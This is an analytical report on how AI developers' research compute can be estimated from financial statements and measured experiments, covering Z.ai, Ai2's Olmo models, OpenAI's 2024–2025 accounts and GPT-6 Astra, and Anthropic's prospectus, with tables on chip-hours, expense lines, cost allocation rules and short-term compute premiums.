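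Z.ai's research expense was 3.18 billion yuan in 2025, up 44.9%, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it was 2.13 billion yuan, or about $317 million, a third more than a year earlier. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) also reports a "compute multiplier", which is the revenue from its online platform for every yuan spent on compute, whether for training or inference. The multiplier rose about 14-fold in a year and the revenue 28-fold, so total compute spending roughly doubled.

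Z.ai's income statement supports that estimate. Cost of sales rose from 95 million to 702 million yuan, mainly because of computing fees, and research expense minus the whole payroll rose from about 1.1 billion to 1.65 billion. The sum of these two amounts also doubled, and slightly more than half of the increase came from cost of sales. Treating Z.ai's compute bill as research investment would therefore suggest growth of 100%, when its research compute probably grew by about 50%.

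### A developer that measured its own experiments

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit behind the Olmo models, has records from its own chips, so it doesn't have to infer the cost of experiments from accounts. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers a series of models with up to 13 billion active parameters. Before the final runs, Ai2 did 813 development runs to test settings, data mixtures and model designs. The development runs used 459 megawatt-hours of electricity, and the final runs used 913.

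Development therefore took a third of the total. However, the 913 megawatt-hours include the energy used to train six models that Ai2 made for internal experiments and never released. Under the usual definition of a final run, those models count as development, which raises development's share to 40%.

The balance was very different for Olmo 3, a later family of models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) found that development took 82% of 8.34 million chip-hours.

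| Stage of Olmo 3 | All chip-hours | In final runs | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 31.5% |
| Further training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 300,000 | 21,000 | 7.1% |
| Tuning on preferred answers | 67,000 | 2,000 | 2.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 8.2% |
| **Total** | **8,335,000** | **1,485,000** | **17.8%** |

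The change happened mainly because Olmo 3 went through more stages of training. Each stage needed its own experiments to choose settings and data. The later stages had short final runs but took many attempts to get right. The table leaves out 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip, which Ai2 used to generate training data. Including that work lowers the final runs' share of energy use to about 16%.

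In the 2025 paper, development used half as much compute as final training, or a third of the total. The 2026 paper misstates this share as about half of the total, and so understates the shift between the two families. The gap between development and final runs should also be narrower in operations than in dollars, not wider as the 2026 paper argues, because less efficient experiments perform fewer operations per dollar.

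Ai2's records are still the best public evidence of how the share can change at a single developer. Its total compute grew about fivefold, from 1.65 million chip-hours for the earlier series to 8.34 million for Olmo 3. Subtracting development from the earlier total leaves just under a million chip-hours for final runs, compared with 1.49 million for Olmo 3, an increase by a factor of about 1.5. This difference in growth undermines the assumption that final runs take a constant share of research compute. The growth rates themselves are weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, because Ai2 is far smaller than a frontier developer and the two records cover different numbers of models.

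### GPT-5 used less training compute while research spending rose

OpenAI's final training runs appear to have shrunk in 2025 while its research spending grew. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT model had used more than the one before. A press projection that predates OpenAI's audited accounts had its spending on research compute rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

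According to Epoch AI, developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use far more compute productively in post-training, mainly to teach models to reason through problems. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million.

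New post-training methods explain how a smaller run could produce a better model, but OpenAI could also have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Scaling up post-training takes many experiments and a lot of specially prepared data, and both are harder to manage with a larger model. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and OpenAI was under pressure to release a new model, so it probably did as much post-training as it could on a smaller one.

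Epoch AI expected developers to return to larger training runs. It cites an estimate that they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, post-training would match pre-training within eight months, and tripling it after that would double the compute used by the whole run. Developers could then no longer get gains from post-training with little extra compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though it allowed that a shortage of data or training environments could prevent this.

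The compute comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations and marks the estimate as low-precision. The middle of the hardware ranges given earlier implies about 2 × 10^26 operations at 30% utilisation, about three times as much. GPT-5 could have used less compute than either estimate, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much less.

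OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its statements about the training run support the prediction. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the company had for the first time used more than 100,000 chips for pre-training, at its Stargate site in Texas. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经), describes Astra as OpenAI's largest training project so far.

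Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives an outside cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion for 90 to 120 days of training at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. With 100,000 GPUs, that comes to 216 million to 288 million chip-hours, which is within the range for GPT-4.5. But if OpenAI used Nvidia's GB200 generation, each chip would have about 2.5 times the rated speed of an H100, and the run's compute would exceed even the highest estimate for GPT-4.5.

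Astra's pre-training would be 6–11% of the $9 billion projected for OpenAI's research compute in 2025. The true share is probably lower if research spending kept rising in 2026, but the estimate may leave out much of the model's reinforcement learning, which would raise the share. OpenAI could therefore have trained its largest model ever without spending a larger share of its research compute on final runs than it did in 2024.

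### When training looks like inference

Reinforcement learning has made it harder for outsiders to tell which chips are used for research. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task many times, and a program or another model scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats. Generating the attempts is inference, the same process that produces text for customers.

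Ai2 measured the chip-hours used in the final run of its larger Olmo 3 reasoning model. The chips that generated attempts used 68,500, and a separate group that updated the model used 27,400. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each and took about eight times as long to produce as the matching update, so the updating chips sat idle about three-quarters of the time. An outsider with a log of what each chip was running would classify 71% of the combined chip-hours as inference, though all of them went into building the model.

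Generating attempts took 11% of Olmo 3's total chip-hours, so misclassifying that compute would have had a modest effect. The error could matter much more at a company that relies heavily on reinforcement learning. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, has the same design and size as GLM-5.2 and differs only in the scale of its post-training. Z.ai spent a month on this post-training and reports that GLM-5.3 completes over 50% more tasks in the company's own coding tests. For a release like this, nearly all the new training compute goes into post-training, and much of that may be inference.

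Reinforcement learning complicates cost estimates as well as classification. It requires generating text, and chips perform fewer operations per second doing that than during pre-training. If an analyst converts operations to dollars assuming 25% utilisation when the chips achieved 10%, the estimate for that stage will be 60% too low. As more of the budget moves into reinforcement learning, final runs will also look smaller when measured in operations, even if spending on them stays the same.

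Serving customers can contribute to research too. Z.ai collects records of long tasks from developers who use its models, filters them and uses them in training. Its software also lets training share a data flow with large-scale inference, and Z.ai applies what it learns about scheduling either one to the other. When a paying customer's request later becomes training data, the cost of serving it is counted in cost of sales, although the next model also benefits. A company can classify compute by its immediate purpose, but it can't easily divide the cost of such a request between sales and research.

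### Forecasting from final runs alone

A forecaster who estimates total research compute from final training runs needs to know what share those runs take and whether that share is stable. The evidence on its size is fairly good, with estimates between about a tenth and a quarter at three companies with very different budgets. There is almost no evidence on whether the share is stable at a frontier developer, because no public estimate covers the same company in two different years.

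The share also varies too much between companies for one company's share to be used to estimate another's spending. Applying OpenAI's multiple of about ten to MiniMax would give $320 million, more than twice what MiniMax spent.

Following a single developer's flagship models does not give a reliable growth rate either. If GPT-4.5 cost $390 million and Astra between $500 million and $1 billion, the cost of OpenAI's largest run grew by a factor of 1.2 to 1.9 a year over the 18 months between them. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million, as in Epoch AI's illustration, the factor was 1.8 to 2.9. This range is consistent with almost any view of whether spending is slowing down.

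Developers will also have more freedom to change the final run's share of research compute. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that one data centre could already complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month, and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 by the end of 2027. A developer could use that capacity for one very large run or for hundreds of experiments with the same total investment.

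GPT-4.5's poor reception added to doubts about scaling in 2025, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and GPT-5 then broke the pattern of ever-larger training runs. A forecaster who used those two models' training runs to project OpenAI's investment would have predicted a decline in a year when its research compute was on course to grow by about 80%.

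## OpenAI's accounts for 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 relied on press reports about documents that the company had shown investors before the year ended. Audited figures for 2024 and 2025 are now public because a source leaked the financial statements to Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and harsh critic of the AI industry. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gave the main line items in June 2026. The Financial Times independently verified the documents and, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), reported the same totals for 2025.

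OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing a week earlier, so it published no accounts, according to Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026). In December 2026 it was still preparing for a possible listing in 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Outsiders therefore have the main lines of the income statement but not the notes, where a company normally explains what each line includes.

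| Expense | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Charged by Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | 2.5x | $10.59 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion | 2.8x | $6.05 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | 5.2x | $0.53 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | 1.7x | $0.04 billion |
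| **Total** | **$12.48 billion** | **$33.98 billion** | **2.7x** | **$17.21 billion** |

Revenue grew 3.5x, from $3.7 billion to $13.07 billion. Research and development cost more than OpenAI's entire revenue in both years.

### The 2024 accounts and the earlier estimates

The audited research expense for 2024 was $2.8 billion higher than the $5 billion that Epoch AI had estimated for research compute. Staff pay could account for the difference, which is 36% of the research expense and within the 29–49% that Cottier and colleagues attributed to research staff. If the accounts spread part of the research compute cost over several years, as the investor documents did, the difference would be $3.8 billion, or 49%, at the top of that range.

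Cost of revenue is also higher than the press figures suggested. Epoch AI put 2024 inference spending at $1.8 billion, which it thought implied a plausible gross margin (the share of revenue left after cost of revenue) of about 50%. The audited cost of revenue was $2.65 billion, which gives a gross margin of 28%. Payments to Microsoft probably explain most of the difference. Microsoft receives a fifth of OpenAI's revenue under a revenue-sharing agreement, according to ITWeb's *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question*. A fifth of OpenAI's 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion is $740 million. Adding that to the $1.8 billion for inference gives $2.54 billion, about $110 million less than the audited figure.

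The match could be partly luck, since the $1.8 billion included a projection for the last quarter. But if OpenAI records shared revenue under cost of revenue, that line is not a measure of inference spending. In 2025 the shared fifth of revenue would have been $2.6 billion, more than a third of the line, and none of it would have paid for running models.

### Research compute in 2025

The $10.59 billion that Microsoft charged to OpenAI's research line in 2025 is the best single piece of evidence on research compute. Zitron thinks it is most likely the cost of training models. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, also links the research line to training and the cost of revenue to inference.

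The label "training" is too narrow for the $10.59 billion, which would normally cover all research compute, including the AI that researchers themselves use. If final training runs took about a tenth of the money, as Epoch AI estimated for 2024, they would account for only about $1 billion.

The Microsoft charge probably leaves out some research compute too. OpenAI depended entirely on Microsoft for infrastructure in 2023 and 2024 but now uses several partners, according to Techzine's *OpenAI points to revenue growth to dispel doubts about the company*. The cost of any research run on the other partners' chips would be in the remaining $8.59 billion of research expense, along with salaries, share awards and purchased data.

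The accounts show that research compute charged to 2025 cannot have exceeded $19.18 billion, unless OpenAI recorded some of it in another line. It must have been well below that, because that figure also includes researchers' pay. The $10.59 billion is nearly a lower bound, but it relies on the assumption that Microsoft's charges were for research computing, which is open to some doubt. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg (2025), in *OpenAI's First Half Results*, attributed much of the company's cash burn to research and development costs "for developing artificial intelligence and for running ChatGPT", so OpenAI may have charged some of ChatGPT's running costs to research.

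Any figure between the two is partly a guess. Zitron's *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew* puts the cost of share awards at $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025. If they cost the same in the second half, and 60% went to research staff, the split assumed in Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable*, awards would have taken $3 billion of the $8.59 billion. That would leave $5.6 billion for salaries, data and other cloud suppliers. Research compute would be $10.6 billion if none of that $5.6 billion went on compute and $16.2 billion if all of it did. A cruder method is to apply compute's 64% share of research expense in 2024 to 2025, which gives $12.3 billion.

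Even the low end of the range for 2025 research compute is 18% above the $9 billion that the press had projected. Research compute would have grown between 2.1x and 3.2x from Epoch AI's $5 billion, compared with 1.8x under the press projection. The whole audited research line grew 2.5x, near the middle of that growth range, so it may be more useful for forecasting growth than its mixed contents suggest. But two years of accounts are too few to check whether compute's share of the line is stable.

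### Where OpenAI records the cost of free users

ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, of whom about 50 million pay. *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), a report by the financial data company PitchBook, estimates that inference for the rest costs about $2.9 billion. OpenAI could record that cost in cost of revenue or in sales and marketing. Palazzolo and colleagues' wording also allows for some of it to be in research. The table uses PitchBook's estimate as the cost for 2025 and assigns all of it to each line in turn.

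| Line that contains free users' inference | Research expense without it | Cost of revenue with it | Research as a share of the two | Gross margin counting free users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $19.2 billion | $7.5 billion | 72% | 43% |
| Sales and marketing | $19.2 billion | $10.4 billion | 65% | 20% |
| Research and development | $16.3 billion | $10.4 billion | 61% | 20% |

Research expense is the same in the first two cases, so a forecaster who uses that line directly doesn't need to know which one applies. But if OpenAI recorded free use as marketing, a forecaster who estimates research compute by subtracting cost of revenue from the total compute bill would count $2.9 billion of ordinary ChatGPT traffic as research.

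The most direct evidence suggests that OpenAI counts inference for non-paying users as cost of revenue. The Information reported in April 2026 that OpenAI does this "by default", unlike Anthropic, in a passage that a reader quoted in the comments on Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*. The article itself makes the same assumption when it argues that OpenAI's gross margin rose from 28% to 43% even though it served hundreds of millions of people for free, contradicting Zitron's long-standing claim that AI companies lose money on each customer they serve.

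Zitron has since argued that the $5.73 billion sales and marketing line, which is larger than Coca-Cola's annual marketing budget, probably includes inference costs, which would overstate the gross margin. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI“57亿美元销售费用”，比可口可乐还多，可能把毛利率“做高”了* reports his view. The Information notes that some AI startups do classify inference this way. The size of the line is also hard to explain otherwise. Epoch AI's study of OpenAI's profitability allowed only $0.5 billion for sales and marketing during the months when GPT-5 was the company's main model, and even four times that amount would be only $2 billion.

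Press figures for inference also support Zitron's argument. Sacra, a private-company research firm, puts OpenAI's 2025 inference costs at $8.4 billion, more than the entire audited cost of revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that the cost of running models quadrupled that year. Microsoft's share, a fifth of revenue, would have grown 3.5x, as revenue did. If these two costs made up nearly all of cost of revenue in 2024, as the earlier arithmetic suggests, that total should have grown at least 3.5x, but it grew 2.8x. Either OpenAI recorded some of its 2025 inference costs elsewhere, or the press figures measure something different from the accounts.

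Microsoft's charges, however, suggest that OpenAI did not treat free use as marketing. If it did, the cost of free use on Microsoft's cloud should be part of the $527 million that Microsoft charged to sales and marketing. Microsoft's charge to cost of revenue, minus a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, was about $3.4 billion. Free users would then account for at most 13% of the cost of serving people from Microsoft's cloud, although they make up about 94% of all users. They presumably send fewer and cheaper requests than subscribers, but 13% still looks low. OpenAI may have served free users mostly from other clouds, which would weaken this argument.

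OpenAI probably records most free use in cost of revenue and some inference, perhaps for trials and promotions, in sales and marketing. The split can't be worked out from the "adjusted" gross margin that OpenAI gave investors. The Decoder reports that this margin was 33% in 2025, which implies serving costs of about $8.8 billion, or $1.3 billion more than the audited cost of revenue. But in 2024 it was 40%, which implies serving costs $430 million below the audited figure. OpenAI evidently makes more than one adjustment, so the $1.3 billion can't be taken as the cost of free users.

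Later coverage has not resolved the question. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, citing documents OpenAI shared with shareholders, reports a 39% gross margin and more than $2.3 billion in share awards for the first quarter of 2026. It does not break down sales and marketing.

### Inference by OpenAI's own researchers

OpenAI's researchers also use a growing amount of inference, mostly through coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the median researcher used $2,400 of inference a day in October at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, up 62% from September. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000. OpenAI had put the median at just over $600 in mid-August.

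These amounts are based on list prices and are not what OpenAI spends, although TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes them as daily expenditure. A list price includes a profit margin and covers Microsoft's share of revenue, which OpenAI presumably does not owe on its own use. In 2025, OpenAI's cost of revenue excluding that share was about 37% of revenue. If the same ratio applied to internal use, usage priced at $2,400 would cost OpenAI about $900. The real cost could well be lower, since the 37% probably includes the cost of serving free users, who bring in little or no revenue.

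When OpenAI is short of chips, list price can be a fair measure of what it gives up by using capacity it could otherwise have sold. According to The Decoder, the company had to buy expensive capacity at short notice in 2025 when demand exceeded its forecasts. But an estimate of how much a company invests should use the amount it paid.

The median roughly quadrupled between mid-August and October, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during that period. If researchers switched to a model with a higher list price, the dollar value of their use would have risen faster than the number of chips they used.

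The two percentiles imply a mean of at least $3,260 per researcher per day, since a tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day and another 40% used at least $2,400. For every 1,000 researchers, that comes to at least $815 million over 250 working days at list prices, or about $300 million at the 37% ratio. This is small next to a research expense of $19.18 billion, but it would not stay small for long if use kept growing at near the recent rate.

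Most of this inference is capability investment. OpenAI's agents launch and monitor training runs and write research code to help produce later models. The money spent on them could also go to other research inputs. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Mink reports in *OpenAI opens the books on its AI research intern* that by September the agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human research.

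Some of this use serves purposes other than improving capabilities. Agents also write code for the systems that serve customers, which may lower running costs without improving any model. Staff time on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, and some of that work makes models safer rather than more capable. OpenAI has not published a dollar breakdown by purpose or said which expense line includes this inference, though it would normally fall under research and development. A forecaster who treated all inference as a running cost would count none of it as investment, and the error would grow as agents took over more of the research.

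### The net loss and cash burn

OpenAI's expenses in the first table exceeded its revenue by $20.92 billion in 2025, an operating loss 2.4 times as large as in 2024. Its full net loss was $60.35 billion, mainly because it recorded a $41.55 billion loss on changes in the value of investors' claims. Most headlines about the accounts gave the 2025 loss as about $38.5 billion, nearly eight times the 2024 figure, but that number is almost useless for measuring investment.

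These claims were convertible interests and warrants, which give their holders a right to obtain shares. OpenAI records them as liabilities at their estimated value. When the company becomes more valuable, the claims do too, and the increase counts as a loss. If they rise from $10 billion to $30 billion, the company records a $20 billion loss without having bought any chips. A fall in its valuation would produce a gain, however much it was spending on research.

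The $38.5 billion is the part of the net loss left after OpenAI assigned $21.8 billion to other owners, such as holders of minority interests. This step divides the loss among owners without changing the expenses, although Zitron describes it as removing costs.

Jacobs recognised that the revaluation distorted the result and put the loss without it at about $8 billion, but subtracting $41.55 billion from the full net loss leaves $18.8 billion. The $8 billion figure matches The Decoder's figure for OpenAI's 2025 cash burn.

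Cash burn is also a poor guide to research spending. It was less than half of the research expense in 2025, partly because revenue covered some costs and share awards use no cash. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year, so it had used some computing capacity that it had not yet paid for.

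## Anthropic's prospectus and the division of one pool of compute

OpenAI's leaked accounts show its research expense but not its total compute bill. Anthropic's total is public. The company filed a prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. Anthropic (2026) announced that the share sale closed on 20 November.

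Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $7.33 billion in 2025, 58% of its total operating expenses of $12.65 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. They cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. These totals cover every use of compute, so they overlap with the other expense lines in the table.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
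| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14x |
| Cost of revenue | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3x |
| Sales and marketing | $0.12 billion | $3.2 billion | 27x |
| Research, development and administration | $2.1 billion | $11.4 billion | 5.4x |
| **Total operating expenses** | **$3.3 billion** | **$17.0 billion** | **5.2x** |
| Compute and infrastructure, in all lines | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8x |

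The table combines amounts from Tom's Hardware and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Total operating expenses are revenue plus the operating loss. The row for research, development and administration is the remainder after subtracting the two rows above it. Most of that row should be research and development, which Tom's Hardware says grew about fivefold.

### A minimum for research compute

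Tom's Hardware estimated how much compute went to training, research and internal use by subtracting the most that could have gone elsewhere. For the first half of 2026, the calculation is

$8.95 billion − $2.38 billion (paying customers) − $0.64 billion (free access) = $5.93 billion

That is 66% of the compute bill. The same method gives $1.20 billion for the first half of 2025, about half of that period's much smaller bill. The result depends on several assumptions, some of which make it too high and others too low.

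- Cost of revenue contains only compute. Companies normally include other costs of serving customers, such as support staff and payment fees. If these made up a tenth of the line, the minimum would be $0.24 billion too low.

- Free access to Claude cost $640 million. This is probably too high, which again makes the minimum too low. In 2025 the outlet's ceiling for free access, $119 million, was practically the whole sales and marketing line. By 2026 most of that line was commission for the cloud companies and other partners that resell Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that a $2.7 billion rise in partner fees drove most of the line's growth to $3.2 billion. That leaves about $0.5 billion for free access, advertising and sales staff together.

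- Administration used no compute of its own. Any that it did use would be in the $5.93 billion by mistake, though the amount is likely to be small.

- Everything left over is investment in later models. Tom's Hardware doesn't make this assumption, but a forecaster who quotes the 66% as a research share does. If staff use that improves no later model took a tenth of the $5.93 billion, $5.34 billion would remain, or 60% of the bill.

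The remainder's growth rate is less uncertain than its level. If free access had cost nothing in either period, the remainder would have risen from $1.31 billion to $6.57 billion. Pairing the lowest figure for one period with the highest for the other gives growth of 4.5x to 5.5x, and even the low end exceeds the growth of the total compute bill. A forecaster who used the total to track Anthropic's research compute would have underestimated its growth, because serving customers took a shrinking share of the total.

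### How the accounting rule changes the split

The calculation also takes Anthropic's cost of revenue as given, but that figure depends on a judgment about how to divide the cost of shared compute. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware found no disclosure of how the company divides the cost. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that the company assigns capacity to wherever it is most productive. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, it does this with scheduling software that took years to build and works across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

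Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, or $480,000 a day. Customers use them for 16 hours a day, and researchers train models on them for the other eight, at night. The developer could divide the cost by hours of use, which would assign $160,000 a day, or $58 million a year, to research.

The developer could also charge each use only for the cost it adds. It needs all 10,000 chips to meet daytime demand and would pay for them even if they stood idle at night. If running a chip rather than leaving it idle adds 20 cents an hour, night-time training costs $16,000 a day, or $5.8 million a year. Reported research compute is then a tenth as large, even though the chips do the same work.

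Both rules are defensible. Hours are easy to record and check, while added cost is closer to what the developer would save by cancelling the research. The second rule could also assign nearly the whole cost to research, if the developer had rented the chips for training and let customers use them when they were idle.

Anthropic's situation favours something like the first rule. The company says customers want more compute than it can supply, so chips that train models at 3 a.m. could often be earning revenue from customers in another time zone. It would therefore be hard to justify charging research only for electricity.

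Small differences between allocation rules still matter. Moving 10% of Anthropic's compute bill from research to customers would lower the minimum share for research from 66% to 56%. The company's gross margin would fall only from 85% to 80%, because revenue was much larger than the cost of serving customers. A company preparing to sell shares has some reason to prefer rules that count more compute as research, because they protect its margin. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose its rule for that reason.

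Because the pool is shared, research compute can also grow while total compute spending stays flat. Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency. Any chips that such improvements free from serving customers can be used for research, unless new customers use them first.

### The price of short-term compute

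Anthropic's compute bill rose to $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Yicai article *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026). That was 76% more than the $5.6 billion it spent in the second quarter. Much of the new compute was expensive. The amended filing, quoted at length in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), puts compute under short-term commitments at $5.0 billion and says it "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, confirms this and reports that total operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion.

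Anthropic's total compute bill rose by only $4.3 billion from the previous quarter, so the $5.0 billion cannot all be an addition to that quarter's costs. Unless Anthropic gave up some long-term capacity, it must already have been using at least $0.7 billion of short-term compute in the second quarter. Some coverage, including Reuters' *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026), wrongly treats the full $5.0 billion as an addition.

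Anthropic has not said how large the premium is. The table shows how much the quantity of compute would have grown at different premiums, assuming long-term contracts cost $4.86 billion in both quarters.

| Premium for short-term compute | Third-quarter compute at long-term prices | Growth in quantity from second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9.86 billion | 76% |
| 25% | $8.86 billion | 63% |
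| 50% | $8.20 billion | 53% |
| 100% | $7.36 billion | 41% |

If short-term compute cost twice as much, nearly half of the apparent growth came from higher prices. If new long-term capacity also arrived during the quarter, the quantity of compute grew somewhat more than the table shows.

The premium matters much less over several years. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* covers the growth in that spending since 2023. Pricing the third quarter's short-term compute at half its actual cost would lower that growth from about 4.2x to 3.9x a year.

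The premium also has to be allocated between research and serving customers. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and it turned to the short-term market because customer demand exceeded its supply, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. A rule that assigns costs by cause would therefore assign the premium to serving customers, while a rule that charges every chip-hour the same average price would spread it over the whole pool. At a 100% premium, the extra cost is $2.5 billion. If research still used 66% of the pool, the second rule would raise research expense by $1.65 billion without any additional research.

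This distortion may continue. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* quotes Anthropic as expecting its use of short-term compute to keep increasing in the near term.

Anthropic's third-quarter expenses also include $2.0 billion in non-cash charges unrelated to models, for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. If Anthropic assigns these charges to employees' departments, as companies usually do with share awards, part of them will appear as research and development.

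### How earlier estimates compare with the filing

The prospectus can also be used to check what outsiders believed about Anthropic before it published accounts. Epoch AI had estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending from figures in The Information. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training, and a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue implied another $2.7 billion for inference. Epoch AI derived total expenses from an "optimistic" company projection from December 2025 or earlier, which put the loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) at $5.2 billion.

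| 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate | Filed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | −7% |
| Everything else | $2.9 billion | $5.32 billion | −45% |
| **Total expenses** | **$9.7 billion** | **$12.65 billion** | **−23%** |

Epoch AI's compute estimate was good, especially since it came from two separate press figures. Part of the shortfall may reflect how fast Anthropic was growing. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that compute spending in the first nine months of 2026 was $14.4 billion higher than a year earlier, so spending in those months of 2025 was about $4.4 billion. Anthropic therefore spent about $2.9 billion on compute in the fourth quarter, or 40% of the year's total, while Epoch AI's estimate left only $2.4 billion for that quarter. The estimate also had no separate allowance for free access, but free access cost no more than $119 million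 in the first half of the year, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The much larger error in other expenses comes mainly from treating an EBITDA loss as an operating loss. EBITDA leaves out depreciation and amortisation, and the versions that companies show investors often leave out share awards and one-off costs as well. Anthropic's filed operating loss for 2025 was $8.06 billion, nearly $2.9 billion more than the projected EBITDA loss. Share awards probably account for much of the difference. Anthropic excludes them from its adjusted profit for 2026, along with the donation charges and settlement costs.

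The error made Anthropic look more research-heavy. On Epoch AI's numbers, research compute was 42% of total spending in 2025. Applying the same division of compute to the filed totals gives about 35%.

That division is harder to check. Anthropic's gross margin was 12% in the first half of 2025, so a 40% margin for the year would have required about 50% in the second half. That rise is plausible, since the margin had reached 85% by the first half of 2026. However, an error in the inference estimate could have offset one in the training estimate.

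OSNews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* quotes Zitron's October 2025 finding that Anthropic had spent $2.66 billion with Amazon's cloud division that year through September. The filing's total for the same months is about $4.4 billion. The two figures are compatible, since Amazon's share would have been roughly 60%. Treating the Amazon bill as the whole compute bill would have missed the other 40%, though OSNews did point out that the figure excluded Google.

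Press reports became more accurate as the listing approached. Before the amended filing, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* gave third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and $1.70 of revenue for every dollar of compute. These figures imply compute costs of $9.88 billion, within 0.2% of the filed amount. The reported adjusted operating margin was less accurate, at 11% against 15% in the filing. As with the 2025 estimates, compute was easier to estimate than profit, which depends on which costs a company chooses to leave out.

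### What purchase commitments show

Anthropic's amended filing lists $895.4 billion in signed purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure. Earlier reports gave totals of $417 billion, $518 billion, $567 billion and $807 billion. The totals differ partly because Anthropic signed new contracts during the year and partly because the reports counted different things. Forlini's $567 billion, for example, combines the $417 billion already committed with up to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for Google-designed chips. The $895.4 billion excludes that spending, and more than $20 billion expected to go to AMD, because neither deal has a fixed dollar amount. Including both would bring the total above $1 trillion.

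Little of this money is current investment. Anthropic expects to spend about half of it, $447.5 billion, before the end of 2030, and some of the rest as late as 2045, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

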